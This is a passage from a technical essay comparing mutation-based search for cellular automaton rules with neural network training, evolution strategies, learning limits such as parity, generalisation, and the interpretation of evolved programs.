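If this were most of the explanation, scoring tables drawn at random should work almost as well as improving one step by step. A rough comparison is possible using Houghton's sample of ten million random three-colour tables. The proportion with lifetimes above 40 steps was about 0.0014, and lifetimes above 149 were 29 times rarer. Each of Houghton's three schemes created about 20,000 tables, and their median best lifetimes were 40, 48.5 and 149. If 0.0014 is a share of all the tables drawn, 20,000 random tables would include about 28 that last more than 40 steps.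 In six trials out of ten, at least one would last more than 149. Random sampling would then easily beat two of the schemes and match the third. Houghton did not make this comparison, but scoring 20,000 random tables would settle it with little computation.

Complexity is not enough to meet a goal, as density classification shows. A rule that turns every row white is right about half the time, while one that produces an endless, elaborate pattern is never right. Rules that use two neighbours on each side can already produce the 308-step pattern and many other complex patterns. Yet in 300 evolutionary runs over these rules, Crutchfield and colleagues found none that was more than about 58 per cent accurate.

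### Many programs for one behaviour

When many tables do the same job, a search can succeed by finding any of them. For example, 6,561 tables produce Wolfram's 51-step pattern, and they differ only in their eight unused entries. Changing at most eight entries turns any of these tables into any other, and none of the changes affects the pattern.

Biologists call such a connected set a neutral network. Peter Schuster and colleagues studied these networks in RNA, a molecule whose sequence of four chemical letters determines how it folds. In *From sequences to shapes and back* (1994), they found that RNA has far more sequences than folded shapes. Sequences with the same common shape were scattered across the whole space, and neutral changes linked them into extensive networks. A fairly small number of changes could turn any sequence into one with any given common shape.

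In *Robustness and evolvability* (2008), Andreas Wagner found that neutral changes, which leave an RNA sequence's shape the same, can help a search find new shapes. A single sequence with more neutral neighbours has fewer neighbours with different shapes. But a shape that many sequences share has a larger network of sequences, and the neighbours of that network fold into a greater variety of other shapes.

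Karthik Raman and Wagner found the same structure in electronic circuits, which are closer to programs. *The evolvability of programmable hardware* (2011) examines a space of about 10^45 circuits that compute about 10^19 logic functions, an average of about 10^26 circuits per function. Circuits with the same function formed large neutral networks that spanned the space, and a few changes could usually turn a circuit with one function into a circuit with another.

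The 51-step pattern shows when neutral changes help a search. Each of its 6,561 tables has 36 point mutations that affect a used entry. If the pattern produced by a mutation still avoids the eight unused entries, it is the same for all 6,561 tables, so moving among them finds nothing new. If it uses some of those entries, the result depends on their colours, which differ between tables. Together, the tables could therefore have as few as 36 new patterns one mutation away, or as many as 236,196.

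The strongest evidence for this explanation is that, without neutral changes, Wolfram's three-colour search stops one mutation from the null rule. But neutral changes run out as the search succeeds. In the two-colour, range-2 space, nearly all the long-lived patterns use every entry of their tables, so they have no unused entries to vary.

### The bias towards simple outputs

Some behaviours come from more programs than others do. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and writes the results as 0s and 1s. The chance of getting 01 repeated 50 times is 2^−100, the same as for any other string. If the tosses are instead used as the bits of a program, and a 20-bit program prints that string, the chance of getting the string is at least 2^−20. A string with no pattern has no such short program and stays very unlikely.

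Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a version of this for systems much more limited than a general computer. For many such systems, the probability that a random input gives the output x is at most about

2^(−a × K(x) − b)

where K(x) estimates the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. They found the pattern in RNA folding and in several mathematical models. Because the formula gives an upper limit, a complex output can't be common, but a simple one may still be rare.

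For cellular automata with a fixed starting row, the probability that a random table produces a given pattern can be calculated exactly by counting the table entries the pattern uses. If a three-colour pattern uses u entries, those entries must have particular values and the others can have any value, so the probability is 3^−u. The 51-step pattern uses 18 entries, so one in 387 million random tables produces it. For a pattern that used all 26, the figure would be one in 2.5 trillion. With two colours the probability is 2^−u. In the symmetric range-2 space, whether a single cell vanishes immediately depends on three of the 19 free choices, so it does in one table in eight, or 65,536 tables, which matches Wolfram's count.

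Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to evolution in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*. They argue that symmetric protein complexes are common partly because they take less information to specify, so mutation produces them more often, even if selection does not favour symmetry. Other researchers have proposed a similar bias in neural networks.

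This bias can explain which of several solutions a search is likely to find. Among patterns with the same lifetime, one that uses 18 entries is produced by 6,561 times as many tables as one that uses all 26. The bias may also help to explain Wolfram's impression that evolved patterns show more apparent mechanism than random ones, because a repeated mechanism reuses the same entries. But it does not explain how a search reaches very long lifetimes. Patterns that last that long tend to use most of the entries in their tables, so the bias makes a search less likely to find them.

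### Wolfram's irreducibility argument

Wolfram's own explanation combines the number of possible changes, 52 for a three-colour table, with computational irreducibility. He points out that having many directions to try is not enough, because the directions might be correlated, so that if one were blocked, all the others might be too.

He expects irreducibility to make the scores around any table effectively random. With many directions to try, at least one is then very likely to lead to a higher score. In a table with n entries, he expects the search to find such a direction after some fraction of n mutations, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check about k^n tables. He adds that the score has to be computationally simple, such as a lifetime or a width.

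Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin had already analysed random landscapes in *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes* (1987). If the scores of all tables are independent and no two are equal, a table has a 1/53 chance of scoring higher than all 52 of its neighbours. About 48 billion tables in the three-colour space would then be local optima.

Although 52 tables in 53 have a better neighbour, a climb soon reaches one that has none, because each step leaves fewer tables that are better. Suppose a climb starts at the worst table and moves to a randomly chosen better neighbour each time. After one step, about half of all tables are still better on average, then a quarter, then an eighth. After five or six steps, only a few per cent are better, and the 52 neighbours may well include none of them. A more exact calculation gives an average climb of about ln(D) + 1.1 improvements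 for D neighbours, or roughly five in this space. When the climb ends, a little over 1 per cent of all tables are still better on average.

More directions barely help. A four-colour table has 189 neighbours, and the average climb lengthens only from about 5.0 improvements to 6.3.

Wolfram's searches did far better than this. Houghton estimates that only about 0.14 per cent of tables have lifetimes above 40 steps, yet Wolfram's runs reached 107, 162 and 723. Random scores alone therefore do not explain the results.

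### What neutral changes add

Some real lifetimes are tied, so the calculation leaves out neutral changes. If scores were random but ties were common enough, neutral changes might keep the search from ever getting stuck.

But the no-free-lunch theorem covers this kind of landscape, where a new neighbour is no more likely to be good than a table drawn from anywhere in the space. Neutral changes therefore keep the search going but don't make it any better than chance. The search can do better than chance only if the neighbours of good tables are good more often than other tables are.

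Wolfram accepts this. His essay includes an even simpler model, a flat grid of points with random scores, where the search usually gets stuck after a short distance, though often at a fairly high score. The search also gets stuck quickly on a landscape with regular bumps, and it misses an isolated high point. He writes that an upward direction is not enough in general, and that the landscape must also be regular enough for the search to navigate. This changes the argument considerably, because irreducibility does not provide that regularity.

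### Where the regularity comes from

Wolfram's counts for the two-colour, range-2 space show that the regularity is there. About 8 million of the 2.1 billion tables, or 0.37 per cent, have a finite lifetime of at least two steps. If someone shuffled the lifetimes among the tables, a table in this group would have 31 neighbours with randomly assigned lifetimes. The chance that none of them lasted as long as the table itself would be at least

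(1 − 0.0037)^31 = 89 per cent

So at least 89 per cent of these tables would be dead ends, even for a search that accepts neutral changes. In Wolfram's map of the real landscape, 984 of 2,407 patterns, or 41 per cent, are dead ends. The comparison is rough, because he counts patterns instead of tables, and only patterns that the search can reach, but the gap is large.

Regularity also seems to make the search faster than blind sampling. Only one table and its mirror image reach the 308-step maximum, so trying tables in random order would take about 716 million evaluations on average to find either. Roughly one random mutation path in 14,000 reaches that maximum. Repeated local searches are therefore faster if a path takes fewer than about 50,000 evaluations on average, which seems likely but depends on how long the search spends on neutral changes.

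One source of regularity is the order in which a pattern uses its table. Suppose a pattern lives for 50 steps and first uses a particular entry at step 40. Mutating that entry leaves the first 39 steps unchanged, so the new pattern lives for at least 40 steps. What happens after that may be unpredictable.

This gives much better odds than a new table would. If the new endings followed the T^−3.5 distribution that Wolfram found for symmetric three-colour tables, about 57 per cent of the changed patterns that eventually die would last at least 50 steps. So irreducibility and regularity can coexist, because the shared beginning is regular and only what follows is unpredictable.

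The advantage should fade as the search goes on. Once a pattern uses every entry within its first ten steps, any mutation can change almost the whole pattern, so the search is close to starting over. This would help explain why plateaus can become so long. However, the mechanism is specific to lifetimes. In density classification, regularity may come from averaging over many test rows, since changing a rarely used entry alters the result on only some of them.

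### Experiments that separate the explanations

These explanations are compatible, and several may be partly right. They differ in what they predict when someone changes the search:

| If this matters most | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' need for foresight | Let experts test as many changes as they like | They come close to the search |
| Common complex behaviour | Score an equal number of random tables | The best is about as good |
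| Neutral networks | Reject neutral changes | The search stops early |
| Bias towards simple outputs | Compare final patterns with equal lifetimes | Patterns that use fewer entries turn up more often |
| Random-looking scores | Shuffle the scores among the tables | The search works as well as before |
| Regularity | Measure how similar scores are one, two or more changes apart | The search does better where similarity extends further |

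Shuffling is the most direct test of the strong form of Wolfram's argument, and the calculations above show that the strong form would fail it. The last experiment would be more informative than more successful runs, because it could show in advance which spaces and scores suit a local search.

In his follow-up essay, Wolfram puts less emphasis on random-looking scores and more on how irreducible behaviour interacts with simple goals. He describes a fixed network that links patterns one mutation apart, where the score decides only which way the search can move along each link. If this is right, different simple scores should lead to similar kinds of pattern. His experiments support this for height and width, which gave similar maps and equally elaborate results. Because the score sets the direction of each link, changing it during a run can lead the search back to a pattern it has already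 left.

But a simple goal does not guarantee success. "Exactly 50 steps" is as easy to compute as "as many steps as possible", yet most of the three-colour searches for it got stuck. In an example from the follow-up essay, the range-2 space contains a pattern whose width and height differ by a factor of exactly three, but no sequence of accepted point mutations leads to it. Wolfram attributes this failure to irreducible constraints on how patterns grow. If irreducibility explains both the successes and the failures, it does not predict which searches will succeed.

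There is still little independent evidence. Houghton's experiment confirms that mutation and selection reach long lifetimes, but it did not change the landscape, so it does not test whether the search works because of irreducibility.

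## How training a neural network compares

Training a neural network is also a way of finding a program by its score. A network is made of units that each add up weighted inputs and apply a simple rule to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero, and training adjusts the weights. Most parts of training have a counterpart in Wolfram's search for a long-lived cellular automaton:

| Part | Searching for a rule table | Training a network |
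|---|---|---|
| What changes | 26 entries with three possible colours | Up to billions of weights, which can change by tiny amounts |
| Score | Lifetime, to be raised | Loss, to be lowered |
| One change | A point mutation of a random entry | A gradient step, which adjusts every weight slightly |
| Rule for keeping it | Keep it if the lifetime is finite and no shorter | Usually keep it without checking |
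| Basis of the score | One starting row | Training examples |
| Later check | Hidden tests | Test examples that training did not use |

The two methods differ most in how they choose a change. The search mutates a table without knowing whether the change will help, so it has to run the new table to find out. Training calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights together.

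### The cost of a gradient step

Suppose a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, computes h = max(0, w₁x) and outputs y = w₂h. With x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, h is 6 and y is 3. If the correct answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4.

Changing w₁ and running the network again is one way to measure its effect. Raising w₁ to 3.001 lowers the loss to about 3.996, so the loss falls about four times as fast as w₁ rises. Each weight needs its own run, so measuring the effects of N weights takes N runs plus the original.

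Backpropagation gets all the effects from a single run by working backwards from the output:

- The loss changes by 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 for each unit of y.
- y changes by 6 for each unit of w₂, so the effect of w₂ is −4 × 6 = −24.
- y changes by 0.5 for each unit of h, so the effect of h is −4 × 0.5 = −2.
- h changes by 2 for each unit of w₁, so the effect of w₁ is −2 × 2 = −4.

These effects together form the gradient. A gradient step moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its effect. With a factor of 0.01, w₁ becomes 3.04 and w₂ becomes 0.74. The output rises to about 4.50 and the loss falls to 0.25.

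This takes less work because the effect of h is calculated once and reused for every weight that feeds into h, and a large network may have thousands of those. Running a typical network takes about one multiplication per weight. The backward pass takes about two, one for the weight's own effect and one to carry the calculation back to the previous layer. Computing the whole gradient, including the initial run, therefore takes about as much work as three runs.

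Testing each of a billion weights separately takes a billion runs of the network. If a run takes a millisecond, one training step takes about 11.6 days, compared with three milliseconds for backpropagation. Training for 100,000 steps would take 3,200 years with separate tests and five minutes with backpropagation.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to local search, which doesn't have to test every change before making one. It could change all the weights at random and keep the result if the loss falls. But in a space with a billion dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the best one. If the loss is shaped like an evenly curved bowl, this method needs about 3.4 trials per weight to halve the distance to the bottom, even with the best step size throughout, according to an analysis that goes back to Ingo Rechenberg in the 1970s. For a billion weights, that is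 3.4 billion trials, while a single gradient step of the right length would reach the bottom.

Backpropagation needs a score that responds smoothly to small changes, but an entry in a rule table can only switch from one colour to another. Without a usable gradient, a search has to run candidates and score them. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched for new training rules, with a language model writing the candidates as code. Scoring one candidate took 25 complete training runs, and one generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics processors. At that rate, ten generations would take more than 12 days. Only the search for the training rule had to work without gradients, since the training runs inside each trial still used them.

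### Rule arrays as learners

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram tested whether point mutations alone could produce something like a trained network. He used rule arrays, which are grids where each cell has its own rule, chosen from a small set, often of only two. The choice of rules corresponds to a trained network's weights. In one version, each cell applies either AND or XOR to two cells in the row above, and a mutation switches one cell to the other rule.

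The first tasks concerned lifetimes. One run took 1,705 mutations to reach a lifetime of exactly 30 steps with AND and XOR, and 780 of those mutations contributed to the final array.

Another task was to learn a step-like function from numbers to numbers. The position of a single black cell in the top row represented the input, and the position of a black cell in the bottom row represented the output. Wolfram kept each mutation that didn't increase the total error on the training examples. After 50,000 mutations, the array came close to the desired function, and other random sequences of mutations almost always succeeded too. A more densely connected network learned the same function exactly in 1,000 mutation steps. Each of its connections either passed on a bit or flipped it, and each unit output the majority value of its inputs.

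Wolfram then tried a discrete version of gradient descent. He tested every possible mutation and made the one that helped most. This worked for the lifetime of 30, but on the function task the search quickly got stuck from almost every starting point. The effects of single mutations didn't predict the effects of combining them. In a neural network, the effects of very small changes to the weights add up, so a gradient step can change a billion weights together after measuring their effects separately.

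Testing every mutation also takes a lot of computation. An array with n rows and n columns has about n² rules to test, and each test updates about n² cells, so each step takes about n⁴ cell updates, or 100 million for a 100 × 100 array. Wolfram found a method that needs less computation and works backwards through the array, as backpropagation does. Different routes through the array can give conflicting results for the same cell, so he used the majority result. The method's estimates of the mutations' effects were similar to those from direct testing, but he didn't show complete training runs with this method.

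These experiments show that a discrete system can learn without a gradient, though the arrays they produce are untidy and hard to read. The experiments provide little evidence about how well such a system handles new inputs. In the function task, the training examples included every row with a single black cell, so no valid input was left for testing. Wolfram also ran the array on rows with several black cells, but the task doesn't define a correct answer for those. In a separate experiment, a small discrete model trained on a sine wave continued the wave far beyond its training data but failed on a more complicated curve.

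The experiments also don't show how the number of mutations grows with the size of the system. The ordinary network that Wolfram used for comparison had only about 100 weights. A method that needs a few trials per weight is practical at that size but would be infeasible for a network with a billion weights.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies make random changes to all of a network's weights and combine the results. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to language models with between half a billion and eight billion weights. Each step has four parts:

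1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Run each copy on the task and score its answers.
3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its adjusted score, average the results, and add a small multiple of this average to the original weights.

In symbols, the new weights are

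θ + α × (1/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)

where θ is the old weights, α sets the size of the step, N is the number of copies, and Z and ε are each copy's adjusted score and noise. A copy that scores below average also contributes, because its negative Z pushes the weights away from its noise. Wolfram's procedure learns nothing from a rejected mutation except to undo it.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared it with two standard forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which use backpropagation to make high-scoring answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

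| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategy settings for every model but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each. The evolution strategy also used less memory because it didn't store the values that backpropagation uses.

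Thirty copies were enough, even though the bowl calculation suggests that a search over billions of weights needs billions of trials. This is probably because the models had already learned arithmetic and language through gradient descent, and many small changes to the weights may be enough to make a trained model use what it has learned. The bowl calculation assumes that every direction matters equally, which is probably far from true here.

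Reinforcement learning is also a weaker baseline than ordinary gradient training. On Countdown, the model is scored only after it completes an answer, and the score can't be differentiated exactly through the choice of words, so PPO and GRPO estimate the gradient from sampled answers. The results therefore show that random changes can compete with an estimated gradient on this task, but not whether they can compete with an exact one.

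Evolution strategies are most useful when the score is hard to differentiate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the score depends on how a model's answer to a question compares with its answer to a separate question about its own knowledge. Standard backpropagation treats the two questions as independent inputs and can't calculate a gradient across them, but an evolution strategy needs only the final score.

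Training a language model from scratch takes far more copies. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues made this possible by simplifying the noise in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025). Independent noise for a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights takes 16.8 million random numbers. Their simplest version multiplies a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so it needs only 8,192. For models with a billion weights and many copies, this made training about a hundred times as fast as with the usual evolution strategy.

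Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model that uses only whole numbers, with up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per training step. It encoded new text at 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model they trained with backpropagation. Lower is better, but both figures are poor, since large language models use less than one bit per byte of English. The two models also differed in structure and in the kind of numbers they used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

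Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of scores, an evolution strategy's average update approaches the gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the noise shrinks fast enough. In that case, the strategy estimates the gradient by trial and has the same strengths and weaknesses as gradient descent, but it needs many more runs.

### What average scores can't reveal

Point mutation, evolution strategies and gradient descent usually share a limit, because all three learn from averages over many examples. Parity functions show how serious this limit can be. In one example, each input has 50 bits, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out the subset from random inputs and their answers.

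Every wrong guess at the subset, even one that is off by a single bit, is right on exactly half of all inputs, so the score gives no sign that a guess is close. The exact-string problem has the same difficulty, but here no choice of candidate program can get around it. A program's correlation with a parity function is twice its accuracy minus one. For any program that always outputs 0 or 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^50 parity functions add up to exactly 1, so at most a million of the correlations can be larger than 0.001 in size. For every other parity function, the program's accuracy is between 49.95 and 50.05 per cent, which is hard to tell from chance.

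If a search can't detect correlations below 0.001, one trial can single out at most a million of about 1.1 × 10^15 possible subsets, or fewer than one in a billion. The search therefore needs hundreds of millions of trials to have an even chance of finding any signal. With 100 bits, it needs more than 10^23 trials.

Yet the problem is easy for a method that looks at individual examples. With three bits, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for bits in the subset and 0 for the others. If input 110 gives 1, then s₁ + s₂ must be odd. If 111 gives 0, then s₁ + s₂ + s₃ must be even, so s₃ is 1. If 011 gives 1, then s₂ + s₃ must be odd, so s₂ is 0 and s₁ is 1. The subset is the first and third bits. With 50 bits, the same elimination finds the subset from 60 random examples about 99.9 per cent of the time, if all the answers are correct.

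Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model, a general model of learning from averages, in 1993. The learner can ask for the average value of any simple function of the input and the answer, and receives it with a small error, but never sees an example. Kearns proved that no such learner can efficiently learn parity functions. Leslie Valiant later defined a model of evolution in which programs mutate and survive according to their average performance, and showed that whatever can evolve efficiently in it can also be learned from statistical queries. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that Valiant's model is equivalent to learning only from queries about how well a given function correlates with the answers.

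Gradient descent runs into the same limit when it averages over many examples. For squared error, the effect of a weight on the average loss is twice the average of

(output − correct answer) × effect of the weight on the output

The correct answer affects this formula only through its correlation with another function, meaning the average of their product. This correlation is tiny for almost every parity function, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct, and noise or rounding hides the difference.

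There are several ways out:

- **Small batches and precise arithmetic.** A gradient calculated from one example depends directly on that example's answer. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues proved in 2021 that gradient descent can then imitate any efficient method of learning from examples, including elimination. The arithmetic has to be precise enough for the batch size, and the network in the proof is specially built for the purpose.
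- **A small subset.** If the answer depends on only three of the 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible subsets. Ordinary networks can learn such functions, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the subset.
- **Uneven inputs.** If each bit is 1 nine times out of ten, the bits in the subset vary together with the answer and the others don't. This signal weakens as the subset grows.
- **Intermediate answers.** If the examples also give the parity of the first two bits in the subset, then of the first three, and so on, each stage is easy to learn. The simpler logic functions helped programs in Avida to reach EQU in a similar way.

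Program search can also avoid the limit if its evaluator reports the result of each test and the search uses those results separately. The solver methods described earlier do this, but Wolfram's procedure reduces everything a candidate does to a single number.

### From training examples to new inputs

A program that passes every test may do so by chance. Suppose someone generates tables of random yes-or-no answers to all 128 seven-bit inputs and keeps the first table that is right on the 64 inputs used as tests. Each of its other 64 answers still has a 50% chance of being right.

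Networks differ from such a table because each weight affects the answers to many inputs, which makes some functions far more common than others. A single unit with two input bits is a small example. Suppose it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, where w₁, w₂ and b can each be 1 or −1. Three of the eight settings always output 0, and the other five each give a different function, so ten of the 16 possible functions of two bits never appear.

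In larger networks, this unevenness favours simple functions, as in the systems that Dingle and colleagues studied. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, a paper by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), reports Mingard and colleagues' (2025) finding that the probability of getting a function from random weights falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. When Mingard and colleagues made the networks behave more chaotically, the bias towards simple functions weakened and the networks did worse on new data. This supports the view that the bias helps networks to generalise, meaning to give correct answers on inputs outside the training data.

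A calculation shows why common functions are easier to learn. Suppose one random network in a million computes the right function, so about a million draws are enough to find it. With 600 training examples, there is less than a 5 per cent chance that any of a million networks fits all the examples but is wrong on more than 2.8 per cent of new inputs. With 16 examples, the same calculation guarantees nothing. The calculation also doesn't apply directly to local search or gradient descent, because their later candidates depend on how earlier ones scored.

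### Does generalisation need the gradient?

A large network can usually fit its training examples in many ways, some of which fail on new inputs. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), researchers widely believe that gradient training itself favours the solutions that generalise. The alternative, the volume hypothesis, is that most weight settings that fit the examples also generalise, so almost any method of finding one would work.

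In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the volume hypothesis by drawing complete sets of weights at random until one classified every training image correctly. According to slides for the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network had more than 10,000 weights and had to tell apart two classes of image, using between two and 32 training images. It was large enough that some sets of weights would fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Even so, the randomly drawn networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small batch of examples.

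This result depends on how the networks were compared. Chiang and colleagues grouped them by training loss and compared accuracy within each group. Without this grouping, gradient descent did much better, according to the slides, because most randomly drawn networks had a higher loss. They also tried a search that changes one weight at a time, much like point mutation, and found similar accuracy on larger sets of images.

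Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of the agreement to the starting weights in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They trained networks on 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, gradient descent reached 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images, close to the 82.8 per cent of randomly drawn networks. Those starting weights were so large that as soon as the network classified the training images correctly, the loss became tiny and training almost stopped. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent.

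So the randomly drawn networks made more than four times as many errors as those trained by gradient descent, but did far better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The network's structure accounts for much of the generalisation in this test, and gradient training adds a large improvement. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network helped gradient descent but not random drawing.

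Random drawing soon becomes impractical. A random function has one chance in 65,536 of classifying 16 images correctly when there are two classes, and one in 4.3 billion for 32 images. Pakman and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, without waiting for them to turn up by chance. It flips a few weights at a time and steers towards combinations that it has rarely visited. They applied it to networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, with ten classes of image. For their basic network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among all the networks that fit the training images with the average accuracy after gradient descent, in per cent:

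| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap narrows as the number of images grows. Pakman and colleagues use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used more data and found that typical fitting networks often did as well as trained ones. However, a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods improve. As the number of images rose from 30 to 600, the ratio of the random networks' errors to the trained networks' errors rose from 1.7 to 2.2 on digits but fell from 1.7 to 1.4 on clothing. It is therefore unclear whether random networks would eventually catch up. Networks with only two possible values for each weight may also not be typical.

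Mathematical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified network that has to reconstruct a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. They proved that, as the network gets wider, randomly drawn solutions become no better on new measurements than a network drawn without looking at the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent succeeds in such cases, so gradient descent is necessary in those cases. But for one version of the network, they proved that random solutions become perfect as the number of layers grows.

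Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, obtained a more favourable result for ordinary networks whose units replace negative totals with zero. Suppose that a small network with w units per layer and d layers can explain the data, and that someone draws a larger one, with W units per layer and D layers, at random from all those that fit n examples. With high probability, its error rate on new inputs is at most about

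w × d × W × D / n

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The small network can be built into the large one in an enormous number of ways, and these outnumber the large networks that fit the examples but generalise badly. If w is 10, d is 2, W is 1,000 and D is 10, the product is 200,000, whereas the large network has about 10 million weights. The bound becomes useless if W grows while n stays the same, so it doesn't contradict the result about wide networks.

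Madhow and Wang point out that nobody could feasibly run such a random learner. With ten classes and 600 training images, a random function has a one in 10^600 chance of fitting the data. Even if a typical network that fits the data generalised as well as a trained one, people would still need the gradient to find it.

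## Working out how a found program works

A search returns a program and its score, but no explanation of how the program works. The search selects candidates by their behavior, so a tidy mechanism has no advantage over a tangled one that scores the same.

The score also doesn't show what kind of improvement produced it. Pelleriti and colleagues point out that a gain can come from a new algorithm, from retuned constants, from ideas the language model already had, or from overfitting. The difference matters when conditions change. Crutchfield and colleagues evolved two rules for density classification that were almost equally accurate on 149 cells, then tested both on longer rows:

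| Pattern the rule produces as it runs | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Stripes | 76.6% | 68.7% | 64.1% |

It is hard to tell from the figures for 149 cells that one rule will work much better than the other on longer rows. Predicting this requires knowing how the rules work.

### Engineered, minimal and evolved arrays

In his essay on machine learning, Wolfram compares three ways of getting a rule array, the grid whose cells each apply AND or XOR. One of his examples is rule 30, which sets a cell's new colour from its left neighbour p, its own colour q and its right neighbour r:

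p XOR q XOR r XOR (q AND r)

The terms after p are equivalent to "q or r", so the result is 1 when exactly one of p and "q or r" is 1. Wolfram turned the formula into a diagram of operations, then turned the diagram into an array. A reader can use the diagram to follow what each part of the array does.

He also used a satisfiability solver to find the smallest arrays. Two tie as the smallest for rule 30, and neither has an obvious structure that shows how it works or which function it computes. The arrays he found by mutation look just as messy.

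Wolfram reports that the engineered arrays are considerably larger than both the minimal and the evolved ones. He gives no sizes for this comparison and does not compare all three methods on the same function. His engineered examples compute rules 30 and 110, while the evolved array he shows developing step by step computes rule 254, which gives 1 unless all three inputs are 0. That evolved array is larger than the smallest one for rule 254. The engineered arrays also omit the part that copies the inputs to where they are needed, so complete versions would be even larger.

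Small programs are often hard to read because one operation serves several purposes, or serves an unexpected one, as the third instruction of Massalin's signum program does.

From these experiments, Wolfram concludes that machine learning systems will in general have no detailed explanation. People can trace every step but won't find a higher-level reason why the steps give the right result. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, so that its pattern reflects only which stones were there.

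He also sees a trade-off between power and predictability. To know in advance what a system will do, people have to make it computationally reducible, so that shortcuts exist, but a system that makes the fullest use of computation will behave irreducibly. He thinks every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where prediction is still possible, but doubts that these will always cover what people want to know.

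Two results in the same essay suggest that found programs are hard to understand partly because of the search method. One goal was a pattern that lives exactly 50 steps in an array that mixes two cellular automaton rules. A person can meet this goal by placing a single cell with the second rule in the right position, but mutation normally misses this solution. Another goal was a lifetime of 30 steps with AND and XOR. A search that started from a uniform array and always made the best available change found a solution that Wolfram calls "mechanical". Both goals had readable solutions, but random mutation usually found others.

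### Moving boundaries in density rules

Evolved rules can be explained even when their tables are unreadable. *The evolution of emergent computation* (Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1995) explains evolved cellular automata through the boundaries that move across the row of cells. A later paper by Crutchfield and colleagues compares reading the 128 table entries to explaining a pocket calculator by the motion of its electrons.

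Their method first identifies regions with a simple repeating pattern. In the checkerboard rule, these regions are all white, all black, or alternating black and white. It then removes the regions from the picture and leaves only the boundaries between them, which the researchers call particles. Each kind of particle moves at a fixed speed, and each collision has a predictable result.

For example, suppose a ring of 149 cells has settled into a block of 60 white cells followed, to its right, by a block of 89 black ones. The rule then works as follows:

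1. Where black meets white, reading from left to right, the boundary stays still.
2. Where white meets black, a checkerboard appears and spreads one cell per step in both directions.
3. The left edge of the checkerboard crosses the white block and reaches the still boundary after 60 steps. The right edge needs 89 steps to cross the black block, so it is still on its way.
4. The collision produces a new boundary, with black behind it, that moves right at three cells per step.
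5. The new boundary starts 120 cells behind the right edge of the checkerboard and gains two cells per step, so it catches up after another 60 steps. The two boundaries vanish and the whole row is black.

The rule thus compares the lengths of the two blocks by a race, without any cell having to count. When there are several blocks, such races settle small areas first and then larger ones.

This description also explains the errors. Sometimes the first few steps give the wrong colour the greater total length of blocks. In one row with 48 per cent black cells, the black blocks added up to 65 cells and the white ones to 44, so the race worked as described but gave the wrong answer. In other rows the totals are right, but larger blocks of the minority colour surround small blocks of the majority colour and cut them off. This second error becomes more common on longer rows.

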